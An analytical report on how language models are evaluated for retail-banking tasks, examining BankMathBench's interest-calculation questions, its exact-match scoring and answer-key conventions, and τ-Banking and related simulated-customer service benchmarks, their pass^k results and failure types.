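This also explains why the same release of GPT-4o that helped write the answer key scored only 6.3% on the advanced questions in English. For the key, it only had to supply a formula or a program, and a computer did the calculations, whereas in the test it had to do them itself.

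The two jobs also differed in ways besides the arithmetic. When GPT-4o worked on the key, its instructions included a list of reference formulas, which the tested models did not get. The agreement check then removed many of the questions it got wrong, and the reviewers could correct others. So the contrast shows that GPT-4o could set up many calculations that it couldn't finish, but it doesn't show what GPT-4o would have scored with a calculator.

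Nobody has published that figure. Lee and colleagues tested the closed models only without a calculator and without fine-tuning, and they gave the open models a calculator only after fine-tuning. The gap between 92.7% for Qwen3 8B and 14.4% for GPT-4o is therefore very weak evidence of which model understands bank products better. Even a fine-tuned DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 85.8% on the intermediate questions in English once it had a calculator. To choose between training a small model and buying access to a large one, a bank would need results for both with the same tools.

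### What a calculator cannot fix

Other work supports taking arithmetic away from the model. *CIFQA* (2026) describes a question-answering system in which language models interpret the request, plan the steps and write the reply, while conventional programs do all the calculations. The system answered 95.54% of calculation-heavy queries correctly, compared with 83.66% for the best alternative tested. Its errors came mainly from extracting the wrong details or sending a query to the wrong part of the system. *FinanceReasoning* also reports that pairing a reasoning model with one that writes programs improved results on complex calculations.

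Correct arithmetic still gives a wrong answer if the model applies the wrong rule. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) examined models' wrong answers to questions about credit card agreements and attributed only 14% of the errors to calculation, including miscounted days. Other errors included using simple interest where the agreement required compounding and applying the purchase rate to a cash advance, neither of which a calculator would have prevented.

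The same kind of error appears in BankMathBench. In one example, a customer closes a deposit after 13 weeks, and the question gives 3.36% as the rate that applies. A model that had not been fine-tuned used the ordinary rate of 5.6%, the mistake that would cost a customer who closes early the most. Even with fine-tuning and a calculator, Qwen3 8B got 26% of the advanced questions in English wrong, although the questions included every relevant term. A bank would need to check the model's figures before quoting them to customers.

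Models' scores with a calculator are more useful to a bank than their scores without one. Banks already have software that calculates interest correctly, so they need the model to identify the right product, rate and dates to put into it.

### Old models and unpublished scores

The closed models in the study date from May 2024 (GPT-4o), June 2024 (Claude Sonnet 3.5) and June 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). No scores for current models on BankMathBench have been published, and other researchers can't produce them because the questions are also unpublished.

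Results on a related test suggest that current models would do much better on BankMathBench. AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance* reports scores on 238 hard questions from FinanceReasoning. A large version of Qwen3, from the same family as the 8B model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned, scored 62.61%. Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, scored 81.51%, and the newer Qwen4 Max scored 91.18%. These scores are a reason not to use BankMathBench's 6% to 14% as an estimate of what a bank's assistant can do at the end of 2026. They can't be used as the estimate instead, because the questions are not about everyday bank products and the *FinanceReasoning* paper's scoring rule is more lenient than exact match.

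### Weak points in the test design

Lee and colleagues put questions from the same source through one pipeline, then used four-fifths for training and the rest for testing. They do not say whether they kept variants of a question together when they divided the set. If they did not, a model could train on one question and be tested on the same question with a different amount or a different unknown quantity.

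Even with a perfect split, the fine-tuned models had been trained on thousands of questions with the same structure, the same kinds of condition and much the same wording. The 92.7% measures how well a model handles new numbers in a familiar type of question. It is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a product with terms that the templates leave out, such as an early-closure rate that rises with every three months the customer has held the account. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the set has no questions about funds or insurance, and that a model trained on it may therefore favour the calculations it was trained on.

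The agreement check removes questions on which the two solutions differ, which are likely to include difficult and ambiguous ones. Removing ambiguous questions makes the answer key more reliable, but it also excludes cases in which staff would ask the customer what they meant. The paper does not report how many questions the check removed.

The check can also let errors through. Suppose each solution is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both solutions will be wrong for only 1% of questions, and they would still have to produce the same wrong number to pass. But if both errors come from the same misunderstanding, as many as 10% of the questions could pass with a wrong answer. The errors are unlikely to be independent for the basic questions, because GPT-4o wrote both versions of the solution. Agreement between the two versions mostly rules out slips in writing down the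 formula.

Human review is the safeguard against shared errors. At one minute per item, a single reviewer would need about 230 hours to check the set. The reviewers also saw the proposed answer, which makes it easier to accept a plausible mistake than if they had solved the problem themselves. Lee and colleagues do not report how many items the reviewers changed or how often they disagreed, so the error rate of the finished answer key is unknown.

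A less obvious problem is that banks calculate interest in different ways, and the tested models weren't told which method the answer key used. For savings plans with compound interest, the answer key's formula adds interest monthly and counts each payment from the start of the month.

| Assumption | Value after one year |
|---|---|
| Interest added monthly, payments at the start of the month (the reference formula) | 1,239,724 won |
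| Interest added monthly, payments at the end of the month | 1,233,556 won |
| 6% as the effective yearly rate, payments at the start of the month | 1,238,653 won |

All three are reasonable readings of "6% compound interest", but only the top one would match the answer key. Fine-tuning on questions from the same pipeline teaches a model which reading to use, so some of the improvement comes from learning the key's conventions. Some of the closed models' errors may be correct calculations based on a different assumption, but the published results don't show how many.

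The conventions in the answer key are not entirely consistent either. The printed reference formula for simple interest divides the number of days by 365, but the worked solution for the deposit closed after 13 weeks divides 13 by 52. On that deposit of about 2.2 billion won, the two methods give after-tax results that differ by 43,415 won, so a model that followed the printed formula exactly would get the question wrong.

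### Why researchers use synthetic questions

The first argument for synthetic questions is that they protect privacy. A bank can't easily publish its customers' enquiries, which may reveal their debts, income and family circumstances. BankMathBench contains no customer records, so publishing it exposes no personal information, and this is a large part of the reason a test of everyday banking exists.

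Another advantage is that this pipeline, with only two reviewers, produced more than 25 times as many questions as the experts wrote for the original Finance Agent benchmark. Researchers can also change the interest rates, tax rules and currency to suit another country, or generate new questions when the old ones have leaked into training data. He and colleagues built FinMathBench by a similar method, both to be able to replace leaked questions and to avoid the cost of writing questions by hand.

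Synthetic questions are also easier to mark. Whoever writes the question controls its conditions, so a program can calculate the answer, and no human or model has to judge whether a reply is good enough. A real enquiry may have no single right answer until someone asks the customer for more information.

These reasons support using synthetic questions to test calculation, where BankMathBench fills a real gap, but they give much less support for using its scores to predict how well a model would serve customers. The questions reflect GPT-4o's version of a bank consultation, and the reviewers could reject unrealistic questions but not add ones that GPT-4o had left out. Some of the published examples involve lump sums of 1.5 billion and 2.2 billion won, the larger of which is well over a million US dollars. Few retail customers have that much to deposit, and the extra digits make exact arithmetic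 harder.

The more serious difference is that every question is complete. Lee and colleagues designed them that way because a question with a missing rate or date has no answer to store. They also ruled out unnecessary numbers in the advanced questions, which removes much of the work of selecting the right figure, a step that caused many of the errors on company reports. *MortarBench* (2026) stays closer to real enquiries by basing its questions about mortgage applications on messages from users of a working assistant, which the researchers filtered and rewrote.

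KakaoBank's own customers can ask incomplete questions. Its AI Financial Calculator, launched in June 2025, fills in missing conditions, explains its assumptions and lets the customer change them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KakaoBank Launches 'AI Financial Calculator'*. Jeong (2026), in *Kakao Bank's AI service tops 5 million users in first year*, reports that the calculator is now part of a wider assistant that had passed 5 million users by June 2026. The calculator can do the arithmetic correctly but start from an assumption that doesn't fit the customer's account. Testing for this would require questions with missing conditions and scoring that credits sensible, clearly stated assumptions, and BankMathBench has neither.

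## What an exact-match score on a product question shows

Lee and colleagues published one sample question for each of BankMathBench's three levels without the stored answers, but readers can calculate them from the paper's reference formulas. The calculated answers show that a model can understand a product and still be marked wrong, and that a loose enough marking rule would accept an answer from a model that has misunderstood the product.

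### Four payouts for one savings plan

The basic question concerns a customer who pays 500,000 won a month into a savings account for two years, at an annual compound rate of 5.2%, and wants to know the amount at maturity. The reference formula adds interest monthly and counts each payment from the start of its month. If P is the monthly payment, n the number of payments and i the monthly rate (5.2% ÷ 12, or about 0.4333%), the payout is:

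`P × (1 + i) × ((1 + i)^n − 1) ÷ i`

This gives 12,672,119 won, of which 12 million is the customer's own money and 672,119 is interest.

The question leaves out when in the month the customer pays and how often the bank adds interest. If the customer pays at the end of each month, the factor (1 + i) drops out and the payout is 12,617,443 won. If 5.2% is an effective annual rate, meaning money left in for a year grows by exactly 5.2%, the monthly rate is 1.052^(1/12) − 1, or about 0.4233%. The payout is then 12,656,102 won with payments at the start of each month.

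A model might also overlook the word "compound" and calculate simple interest. The 24 monthly payments earn a combined 300 months of interest, so the interest is 500,000 × 300 × 0.052 ÷ 12, or 650,000 won.

| Reading of the question | Payout before tax (won) | Shortfall from the reference figure | Payout after 15.4% tax (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly compounding, payments at the start of the month (the reference formula) | 12,672,119 | – | 12,568,612 |
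| 5.2% as the effective annual rate, payments at the start of the month | 12,656,102 | 0.13% | 12,555,063 |
| Simple interest (a misreading) | 12,650,000 | 0.17% | 12,549,900 |
| Monthly compounding, payments at the end of the month | 12,617,443 | 0.43% | 12,522,357 |

The misreading falls between the defensible answers, so no single tolerance around the reference figure can accept the three defensible readings and reject the misreading. Under the 0.2% tolerance that *FinanceReasoning* uses, simple interest would pass and end-of-month payments would fail. A tolerance of 0.5% would accept all four answers. Measuring the shortfall against the interest instead of the payout makes the percentages larger (2.4%, 3.3% and 8.1%) but doesn't change their order.

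Tax makes a bigger difference than any of these conventions. Korean banks withhold 15.4% of the interest unless the account is exempt. On the reference reading, that is 103,506 won, or 0.82% of the payout. BankMathBench's advanced questions cover tax, but this basic one doesn't mention it. The Korean version asks how much the customer will receive at maturity. Under Hana Bank's general terms for deposits (*예금거래 기본약관*, 2023), the customer receives the interest less the tax withheld. A model that deducted the tax would give most customers a more useful figure, but it would be marked wrong if the answer key follows the reference formula.

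### How Korean banks count

A bank's own terms resolve most of the ambiguity in the question. Hana Bank's *적립식예금약관* (2016), its terms for instalment savings, counts interest on each payment from the day the customer makes it until the day before maturity. This supports the start-of-month reading for a customer who makes the first payment on opening the account. Common spreadsheet functions default to the end-of-month reading, so a model could easily have learned it. Hana Bank's *『급여하나 월복리 적금』 요약 상품설명서* (2024), a summary of a savings plan for employees, specifies monthly compounding, with simple interest if the customer closes the plan early.

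Banks also count days when they calculate interest, whereas BankMathBench's formula for savings plans uses months. In K bank's worked example for its simple-interest instalment plan, a customer who pays in 3 million won a month for a year at 4.0% earns 778,191 won in interest before tax. The benchmark's simple-interest formula gives 3,000,000 × 78 × 0.04 ÷ 12, or 780,000 won.

The gap of 1,809 won comes from counting interest by the day instead of in equal months. If the plan starts on 8 April 2025, the date attached to the example, the first payment earns interest for 365 days, the next for 335 and the last for 31. The 12 periods add up to 2,367 days, and 3,000,000 × 0.04 × 2,367 ÷ 365 is 778,191.78 won. K bank evidently drops the fraction to get 778,191 won, which an exact-match test with 780,000 in its answer key would mark wrong.

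### Half a won of loan interest

In the advanced question, Mr B takes out a business loan of 108.5 million won for one year and repays the principal in equal monthly parts. The rate is 3.81% for the first six months and 4.11% for the rest. He wants to know how much interest he will pay.

The borrower owes the whole loan in the first month, eleven-twelfths of it in the second, and so on. The monthly balances add up to 57/12 of the loan over the first six months and 21/12 over the last six.

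`First six months: 108,500,000 × 57/12 × 0.0381/12 = 1,636,315.625`

`Last six months: 108,500,000 × 21/12 × 0.0411/12 = 650,321.875`

The total is 2,286,637.5 won, but nobody can pay half a won. Rounding up gives 2,286,638, and dropping the fraction gives 2,286,637. A bank that dropped the fraction from each monthly charge would collect 2,286,632.

The stored answer to this question may be 2,286,637.5 won. In one of the worked errors that Lee and colleagues published, the correct result keeps its decimals, at 1,593,669,445.134 won. Their scoring program ignores differences in format, but they do not report whether it also rounds. If the stored answer does include the half won and the program doesn't round, a model would be marked wrong for giving a whole-won amount that Mr B could actually pay. Banks work in whole won. Hana Bank calculates deposit interest that way, and IBK (2026) drops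 fractions of a won on its savings account for conscripts.

The start date matters far more than the rounding. Hana Bank's business loan agreement counts interest by the day, on a year of 365 days (366 in a leap year), unless the parties agree otherwise. On that basis, Mr B would pay about 2,278,136 won if the loan started on 1 January 2026 and about 2,294,158 won if it started on 1 July. The January loan costs less because February, the shortest month, comes while he still owes most of the money. The question gives no start date, so no model could calculate what he would pay under an agreement like this.

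### A comparison that doesn't settle the choice

In the intermediate question, the customer asks for the difference between the payouts of two products. One is a three-year deposit of 7 million won at 5.2% simple interest, and the other is a savings plan with monthly deposits of 200,000 won for 36 months at 6.5% compound interest.

The deposit pays 7,000,000 × (1 + 3 × 0.052), or 8,092,000 won. The plan pays 7,969,271 won by the reference formula, so the deposit pays 122,729 won more. If payments are made at the end of the month, the plan pays 7,926,337 won and the difference grows to 165,663 won. This 0.5% change in the plan's payout changes the answer to the question by 35%, so a percentage tolerance that works for payouts is much too tight for comparisons.

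The plan's interest is equivalent to a simple rate of about 6.9% a year for the time the money is in the account, compared with 5.2% for the deposit. The deposit holds 7.0 million won for all three years, while the plan takes 7.2 million won in payments that it holds for an average of 18.5 months. A customer who reads only "122,729 won more" would not see these differences and could conclude that the deposit is the better product.

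The right product depends on whether the customer already has the money. A customer with 7 million won in hand can earn more in total from the deposit, but one saving from a monthly salary can't open it at all. Bank staff would want to know which applies before recommending a product, but the benchmark has nowhere to record that question.

Customers do mistake a high rate for a high payout. In November 2022 the reporter Minwoo Lee, in *7% Annual Interest but Only 40,000 Won Interest on 3.5 Million Won?*, described complaints about a 26-week savings plan from KakaoBank, where three of BankMathBench's four authors work. One saver saw a rate of 7%, looked up the interest on the maximum of 3.51 million won and found it was only about 43,000 won. If the payments start at 10,000 won and rise by that amount each week, which gives a total of exactly 3.51 million, each won earns interest for just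 over nine weeks on average. The figure of 43,000 won was correct, but the saver also needed to know why it was so low.

### How far off the wrong answers were

Lee and colleagues measured the size of the errors that one model, Qwen3 8B, made on the advanced questions. They reported the errors as base-1000 logarithms of amounts in won. The table below shows the errors converted back into won.

| Qwen3 8B | Language | Exact matches | Median error, relative to the correct answer | Median error in won |
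|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Korean | 2.75% | 100% | about 89 million |
| | English | 0.50% | 100% | about 89 million |
| Fine-tuned, no calculator | Korean | 1.75% | 1.28% | about 1.4 million |
| | English | 1.75% | 1.89% | about 2.3 million |
| Fine-tuned, with calculator | Korean | 79.95% | 0% | 0 |
| | English | 73.94% | 0% | 0 |

In Korean, fine-tuning cut the median error from 100% to 1.28%, but exact matches fell from 11 to seven out of 399. A bank that looked only at the exact-match score would think the training had achieved nothing. Part of the improvement may be in format, though. The median error before fine-tuning was exactly 100% in both languages, which is what a scoring program would produce if it treated missing answers as zero, so many of the model's replies at that stage may have contained no answer the program could read.

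An error of 1.28% can also be large relative to the interest. On the payout in the basic question, it would be 162,203 won, or 24% of the interest the customer earns. On Mr B's loan, where the question asks only for the interest, it would be 29,269 won, or 1.28% of the interest. The published median combines both kinds of question, so a bank can't use it to work out how wrong the model typically is about the interest.

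The median errors of zero in the last rows do not rule out large errors. A model's median error is zero whenever more than half of its answers are exactly right, however wrong the rest are. The table does not show how large the errors were in Qwen3 8B's wrong answers. The average error over the wrong answers alone, or the size of the worst tenth of errors, would be more useful to a bank.

Small errors don't necessarily come from models that nearly understood the product. The paper's published examples of mistakes point the other way.

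| Account | Mistake | Error in won | Share of payout | Share of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 won a month for two years, 4% simple interest | Wrong formula | 6,080 | 0.12% | 3.0% |
| 2,229.9 million won, closed after 13 weeks | Ordinary rate of 5.6% instead of the early-closure rate of 3.36% | 10,564,374 | 0.47% | 66.7% |
| 1,505.4 million won for two years, 2.89% compound interest | Right formula, wrong multiplication | 11,669,449 | 0.73% | 13.2% |

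The model's formula for the deposit closed early also left out the principal, so that row shows only the effect of the wrong rate. As a share of the payout, the largest error came from the model that set up the calculation correctly, and the smallest from one that used the wrong formula. With a tolerance of 0.5%, an answer could overstate the interest the bank would pay by two-thirds and still count as correct.

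The last column is a better guide because it puts the wrong rate well above the other mistakes, so any tolerance should be set on the interest. Even then, a tolerance doesn't help with the basic question, because the misreading is closer to the reference figure than one of the defensible answers is.

### The case for exact match

The best argument for exact match is that a bank owes its customer one particular sum. Under Hana Bank's general terms, the rate, the period and the tax determine the interest to the won, and a customer can ask the bank to correct a transaction that differs from the facts. Someone who is about to close an account to pay a bill needs the exact figure, though "about 12.7 million" may be enough for someone who is only browsing.

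Exact match is also objective and easy to compute. It is more informative when models have a calculator, because a mismatch then usually means that the model chose the wrong formula, rate or date, or followed a different convention from the answer key.

These are good reasons to keep exact match for questions that specify everything the contract would, but the sample questions leave out the payment dates, the day count and the treatment of fractions, and the basic one also leaves out tax. Although the contract would determine a single sum, each question is consistent with several, and the answer key contains only one of them.

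### Other ways to mark the answers

The simplest repair is to state the conventions in the question. The basic question could add that the customer pays on the first of each month, that the bank adds one-twelfth of 5.2% monthly, that the account is tax-exempt and that the bank drops any fraction of a won from the total. The only correct answer would then be 12,672,118 won, and an answer based on simple interest would be wrong, as it should be. This would take little work, because BankMathBench already controls the conditions through its instructions to GPT-4o.

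The drawback is that customers don't talk like that. A more realistic version would keep the customer's wording and attach the product's terms, which a bank's assistant should have anyway. The model would then have to find the relevant clauses among many details. In Hana Bank's plan for employees, for example, the early-closure rate depends on how much of the term has passed, and the bank truncates that rate to three decimal places before calculating the interest.

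Another option is to mark the formula and the arithmetic separately. BankMathBench already tells models to put their formulas and results in separate tags. A program could evaluate the model's formula, compare the value with the answer key, and then check whether the model's own result matches that value. This would give credit for the formula to the model that multiplied wrongly, but not to the one that misunderstood the savings plan.

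Such a program should compare the values that formulas give, because two correct formulas can look different. It would also need the question to state conventions such as payment timing, or it would mark down a model for assuming end-of-month payments. When a solution has several steps, the marker has to find the step that went wrong. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Park, Lim and Lim, presents an English and Korean mathematics benchmark that tests whether language models can do this with students' work.

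Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess reasoning directly. But in the tests with a calculator, a program did the arithmetic, so those scores come close to measuring whether the model got the formula right.

Weighting errors by their cost to the customer is appealing but hard to do well. The cost in won mostly reflects the size of the deposit. By that measure, the wrong multiplication in the table would count as worse than the wrong rate, although the wrong rate distorts the customer's decision more. The cost also depends on what the customer does next. If a model overstates the payout for closing an account early, the customer may close it and forfeit interest, whereas an equally large understatement may lead them to leave the money where it is.

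The payouts from the deposit and the plan differ by 122,729 won. An error of 1.28% in one payout would be at most 103,578 won, too small to change which product pays more. Overstating the smaller payout and understating the larger one by 1.28% each would change it. A benchmark could report how often a model names the wrong product as paying more, without estimating how much money each mistake would cost. This would be useful alongside exact match for the intermediate questions, but there is no equivalent measure for a question that asks for a single amount.

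None of these changes rewards a model for asking the customer a question. BankMathBench could test this by adapting its reversed questions, which hide one condition and give the answer in its place so that the question can still be solved. If the answer were left out too, the right response would be to ask for the missing condition. The answer key would name that condition and give the correct amount for when the customer supplies it.

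The test would also have to include complete questions, or a model could get full marks for the first step by always asking for more information. With equal numbers of complete and incomplete questions, a model that always asked would score 50% on that step, and so would a model that never did. A person or another model would have to judge whether the model had asked the right question, which would take more work and be less objective than exact match. The extra work seems worthwhile, given how many unstated details the agents in FinCosmos never raised.

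Sometimes the best reply is one that states its assumptions. A model could tell the saver in the basic question to expect 12,672,119 won before tax, or 12,568,612 won if the account is taxable, assuming payments at the start of each month and monthly compounding. The saver could act on that without further questions. BankMathBench's instructions require one final answer, so a marker would need a short list of acceptable amounts, each tied to the assumption that produces it. The simple-interest amount, 12,650,000 won, would not be on the list and would fail even though it lies between two amounts that pass.

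## Simulated customers and multi-step service tasks

In a simulated conversation, the agent can ask the customer for missing information, which a fixed question does not allow. Sierra, a customer-service software company, released τ-Banking in March 2026. The benchmark applies this method to retail banking and measures success by the final state of the bank's database.

### The bank, its rules and its customers

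Shi and colleagues invented a bank with 698 documents, totaling about 195,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Some describe accounts, cards and fees, and others set out procedures for staff. Language models wrote most of the text from a structured list of products and terms, which helped keep details consistent across documents. People then built 97 tasks with the models' help. Two reviewers checked each task, which neither had written, and worked through at least one correct solution by hand.

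An agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51, including those that close accounts and cancel cards, appear only in the documents, so the agent has to find a tool's name there and unlock it before using it. The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the longest requires 33 calls.

GPT-5.2 plays the customer, following a script with conditional rules. In one case, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. Where the script has no rule, the model generates its own reply, so the customer's wording changes from one attempt to the next.

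In one task, which resembles the early-closure request, a customer wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. Under the script, the customer accepts a fee waiver if the agent offers one but never asks for it, because the customer doesn't know it exists. The agent must check for open disputes, pending replacement cards, the age of the account and any balance. The customer owes $75, which the agent takes from their checking account. The agent must then check for earlier attempts to keep this customer, ask why they want to leave, record the reason, and notice that three years with the card qualify them for a free year.

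The correct result is an open card with the fee waived until November 14, 2026, so an agent that closed the card as requested would fail.

### A lost wallet, step by step

Shi and colleagues also published a shortened conversation from the lost-wallet task, with GPT-5.2 as both agent and customer.

1. The customer may have lost a wallet with two debit cards in it, one for each of their checking accounts. The agent searches the documents and suggests freezing both cards.
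2. The customer agrees and gives an email address, a date of birth and a phone number. The agent looks up the customer, logs the identity check, unlocks the tools it needs and freezes the cards.
3. The agent sees that the customer also has a credit card and asks whether it was in the wallet. The customer had forgotten about it, but it was. The agent checks for pending replacements and orders a new card.
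4. The customer is now sure that the wallet is gone and wants to cancel both debit cards and replace them. The agent finds that one of the accounts has a 48-hour wait between cancelling a card and ordering another. The customer decides to cancel both cards now.
5. The agent checks the recent transactions on both accounts, unfreezes the cards, cancels them and orders the one replacement that the rules allow.
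6. The customer reports that the new card has arrived, and the agent activates it.

The question about the credit card is good service, which a single-reply test could not record. But a mistake at almost any step could leave the database in the wrong state. Shi and colleagues do not report whether the agent passed, and the customer's satisfaction at the end does not show that it did.

Later results suggest the task is very hard. *Learning on the Job* includes 28 attempts at it, four in each of seven runs with two models, and all of them failed. In two of those runs, the agent saw the correct actions after a failed attempt and could store a rule for the next one.

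Some failures may involve errors that no customer would notice. The agent's instructions warn it not to unlock tools it will not use, because unused unlocks cause problems in the database log. If the log is part of the state the program checks, one unnecessary unlock would fail an agent that did everything else right.

### Success once and success every time

Shi and colleagues ran each task four times for every combination of model and search method. GPT-5.2 had the best single-attempt success rate (pass^1), 25.52%, when it used command-line searches through the documents. With that method, it succeeded on all four attempts (pass^4) at a rate of only 9.28%. The best pass^4, 13.40%, also came from GPT-5.2, but with a search that ranks documents by similarity of meaning.

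The pass^k estimate for a task is the share of possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes. If a model completes a task in three of four attempts, the estimate is 75% for pass^1, 50% for pass^2, 25% for pass^3 and 0% for pass^4.

If GPT-5.2 had a 25% chance of completing each task, and its attempts were independent, pass^4 would be 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. That is less than one of the 97 tasks, but GPT-5.2 completed 13 tasks all four times. The published figures for pass^1 to pass^4 are enough to work out how many tasks it completed zero, one, two, three or four times.

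| Successful attempts out of four | Tasks, search by meaning | Tasks, command-line search | Tasks expected with equal, independent chances of 24.74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 13 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Three | 4 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Two | 9 | 14 | 20.2 |
| One | 14 | 5 | 40.9 |
| None | 57 | 59 | 31.1 |

The last column uses the model's average success rate with the search by meaning, 24.74%. With that search, the 13 tasks in the top row account for 52 of the model's 96 successes. Claude Sonnet 5 shows the same pattern in *Learning on the Job*, where it completed 24.8% of its attempts. It solved 11 tasks every time and never solved 57 others.

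Four successes in a row on a task are weak evidence that a bank can rely on the model for that kind of request. A model with an 80% chance of completing a task has a 41% chance of completing it four times in a row. Each task also covers only one scenario, so a model that always handles one lost-card request correctly may fail on another where the account has different rules.

Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the agent the necessary documents, the best pass^1 rose only to 39.69%, for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a pass^4 of 26.80%. Giving the agent all 698 documents at once worked less well than letting it search, with a best result of about 12%. With no documents, the average was about 2%, partly because two tasks test whether the agent avoids making up information that isn't there.

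Agents with similar scores can also differ greatly in speed. With command-line search, Opus 4.5 scored 24.74%, less than a percentage point below GPT-5.2. It took about three minutes per task, with a median of 21 seconds per reply, while GPT-5.2 took 26 minutes per task and 187 seconds per reply. These times depend partly on the providers' servers, but few customers reporting a missing wallet would wait three minutes for each reply.

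### What the later scores show

By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score, 51.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard. Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%. The best score had doubled in about nine months.

Artificial Analysis lists these scores without the task version, the search method, the model that plays the customer or the number of attempts, any of which could affect a comparison with the March results. Opus 4.5 scored between 17.78% and 24.74% depending only on the search method. That seven-point range is much smaller than the 26-point rise, so better models are probably the main reason for the improvement. Corrections to the tasks could also have raised scores, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 comes from version 1.0.1 with a keyword search, and should not be ranked with the leaderboard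 scores unless those settings match.

The order of the top three means little. The 0.6-point gap between first and second place is about half a task, since each of the 97 tasks is worth 1.03 points. For Claude Sonnet 5, *Learning on the Job* gives a 95% interval of 17.9% to 32.3%, even with four attempts per task. More attempts would not narrow it much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

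Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, but not precise enough to make a gap of 0.6 points reliable. If each model passed ten tasks that the other failed, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine points either way, so a different set of 97 tasks could easily reverse the gap.

The leaderboard does not show pass^4 either. With an average of 51.3%, pass^4 could be about 7% if every task is equally difficult for the model, or about 51% if the model always solves the same half of the tasks.

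Feedback can improve results on requests that recur. In *Learning on the Job*, Claude Sonnet 5 could write itself a rule after each attempt. If it had failed, it could see the correct actions when writing the rule. It passed 26 of 97 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth, while an agent without this memory showed no such rise. The study comes from the company that makes the memory system, and it used the same tasks each time. At a bank, somebody would also have to notice each failure and work out what the agent should have done.

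### Why the agents failed

Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed attempts and then grouped the explanations. They describe four types of failure.

| Type of failure | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor search and unwarranted assumptions | 23% | The customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards |
| Links between products | 14.5% | The agent recommends a savings account with a bonus rate for cardholders, although another account pays more without the bonus |
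| Order of actions | 5% | The agent files a dispute and then requests a higher credit limit, which the bank refuses while a dispute is open |
| Trust in unverified claims | 4% | The customer says that all their disputes have been approved, and the agent applies the credits without checking |

The shares are rough, since models wrote the explanations, and the four types cover less than half of the failures.

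Order matters because one action can rule out a later one. In another task, a customer wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. A closed account on the customer's record would block the business account. Closing the old checking account would leave the customer with only a 12-day-old one, and the rules require a checking account to be at least 14 days old before the customer can open the new savings account. The agent must open both new accounts before closing the old ones, and explain to a sceptical customer why the requested order would not work. A model that knows every relevant rule could still fail by carrying out the requests in the order given.

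Unwarranted assumptions are the most common of these failures and the most relevant to the early-closure customer, who doesn't name an account.

### The same weakness in other service tests

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested how agents handle incomplete requests across 2,620 problems outside banking. One simulated user asks when "a big game" is on and names the sport, team and month only if the agent asks. Each conversation also includes two follow-up requests that build on the earlier exchange. The best agent resolved 69.6% of individual requests but completed all three in only 39.8% of conversations. All nine agents did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request. A model judge marked the answers, so the exact rates depend on its judgment. The drop still matters for a bank because customers often ask more than one thing.

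*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) presents 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery or ride-hailing firms. The simulated customer starts with a partial account and reveals more depending on how the agent responds. Qwen3-32B offered compensation in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the story on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually made its first offer later, but the customer had still revealed only about a quarter of the story by then.

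Customers agreed to Qwen3-32B's resolution in 86% to 94% of conversations, depending on the industry, although a model judge gave its handling of the complaints only about three points out of five. When Ng and colleagues gave agents the full story from the start, their scores improved, so part of the agents' weakness is in finding out what happened. Written procedures also helped, raising GPT-5's score from 3.45 to 3.92, but adding example cases to the procedures lowered it to 3.58.

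The study does not cover banks, and it has no human agents for comparison, so it cannot show whether trained staff would do better. But banks have more reason than most firms to worry about early offers, because a refund for one disputed payment may satisfy the customer while the fraud behind the payment continues.

*FinMCP-Bench* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is closer to finance but further from a live conversation. It uses 65 tools from a Chinese fund-investment app and 613 samples, some of them based on real users' requests. One language model wrote both sides of the 219 multi-turn conversations. The tested model receives the recorded conversation up to each point and writes the next reply, so its questions cannot change what the customer says, and its earlier mistakes do not appear in the history it receives.

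Zhu and colleagues score which tools the model calls, not whether its answer is right. The highest rate of exactly reproducing the recorded calls was 65.52% on samples that needed one tool, but only 4.10% on conversations. As with exact match on product questions, reasonable alternatives count as wrong, so an agent that got the same information from a different tool would fail. τ-Banking, by contrast, accepts any route to the correct database state. The 4.10% is the best result from a group of six openly available models, so it is weak evidence of what the best current agents can do.

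### Simulated customers and real people

Errors by the simulated customer could make a τ-Banking score misleading. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer-service expertise check 194 conversations, two for each task. In four conversations (2%), the customer made an error that could have stopped even a perfect agent from succeeding, such as inventing identity details. Such errors are too rare to explain why agents failed three-quarters of their attempts.

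But the check shows only that the simulated customer followed the script, not that real customers behave this way. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation lacks the range of expertise, informal language and ambiguity found among real people. In the lost-wallet conversation, the customer supplies three correct identity details in one message and later types a new card's security code and PIN into the chat, although banks routinely tell customers not to share a PIN with anyone.

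*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ-Banking. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

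Their customers also talked differently. This is how GPT-4o compared with the human participants:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

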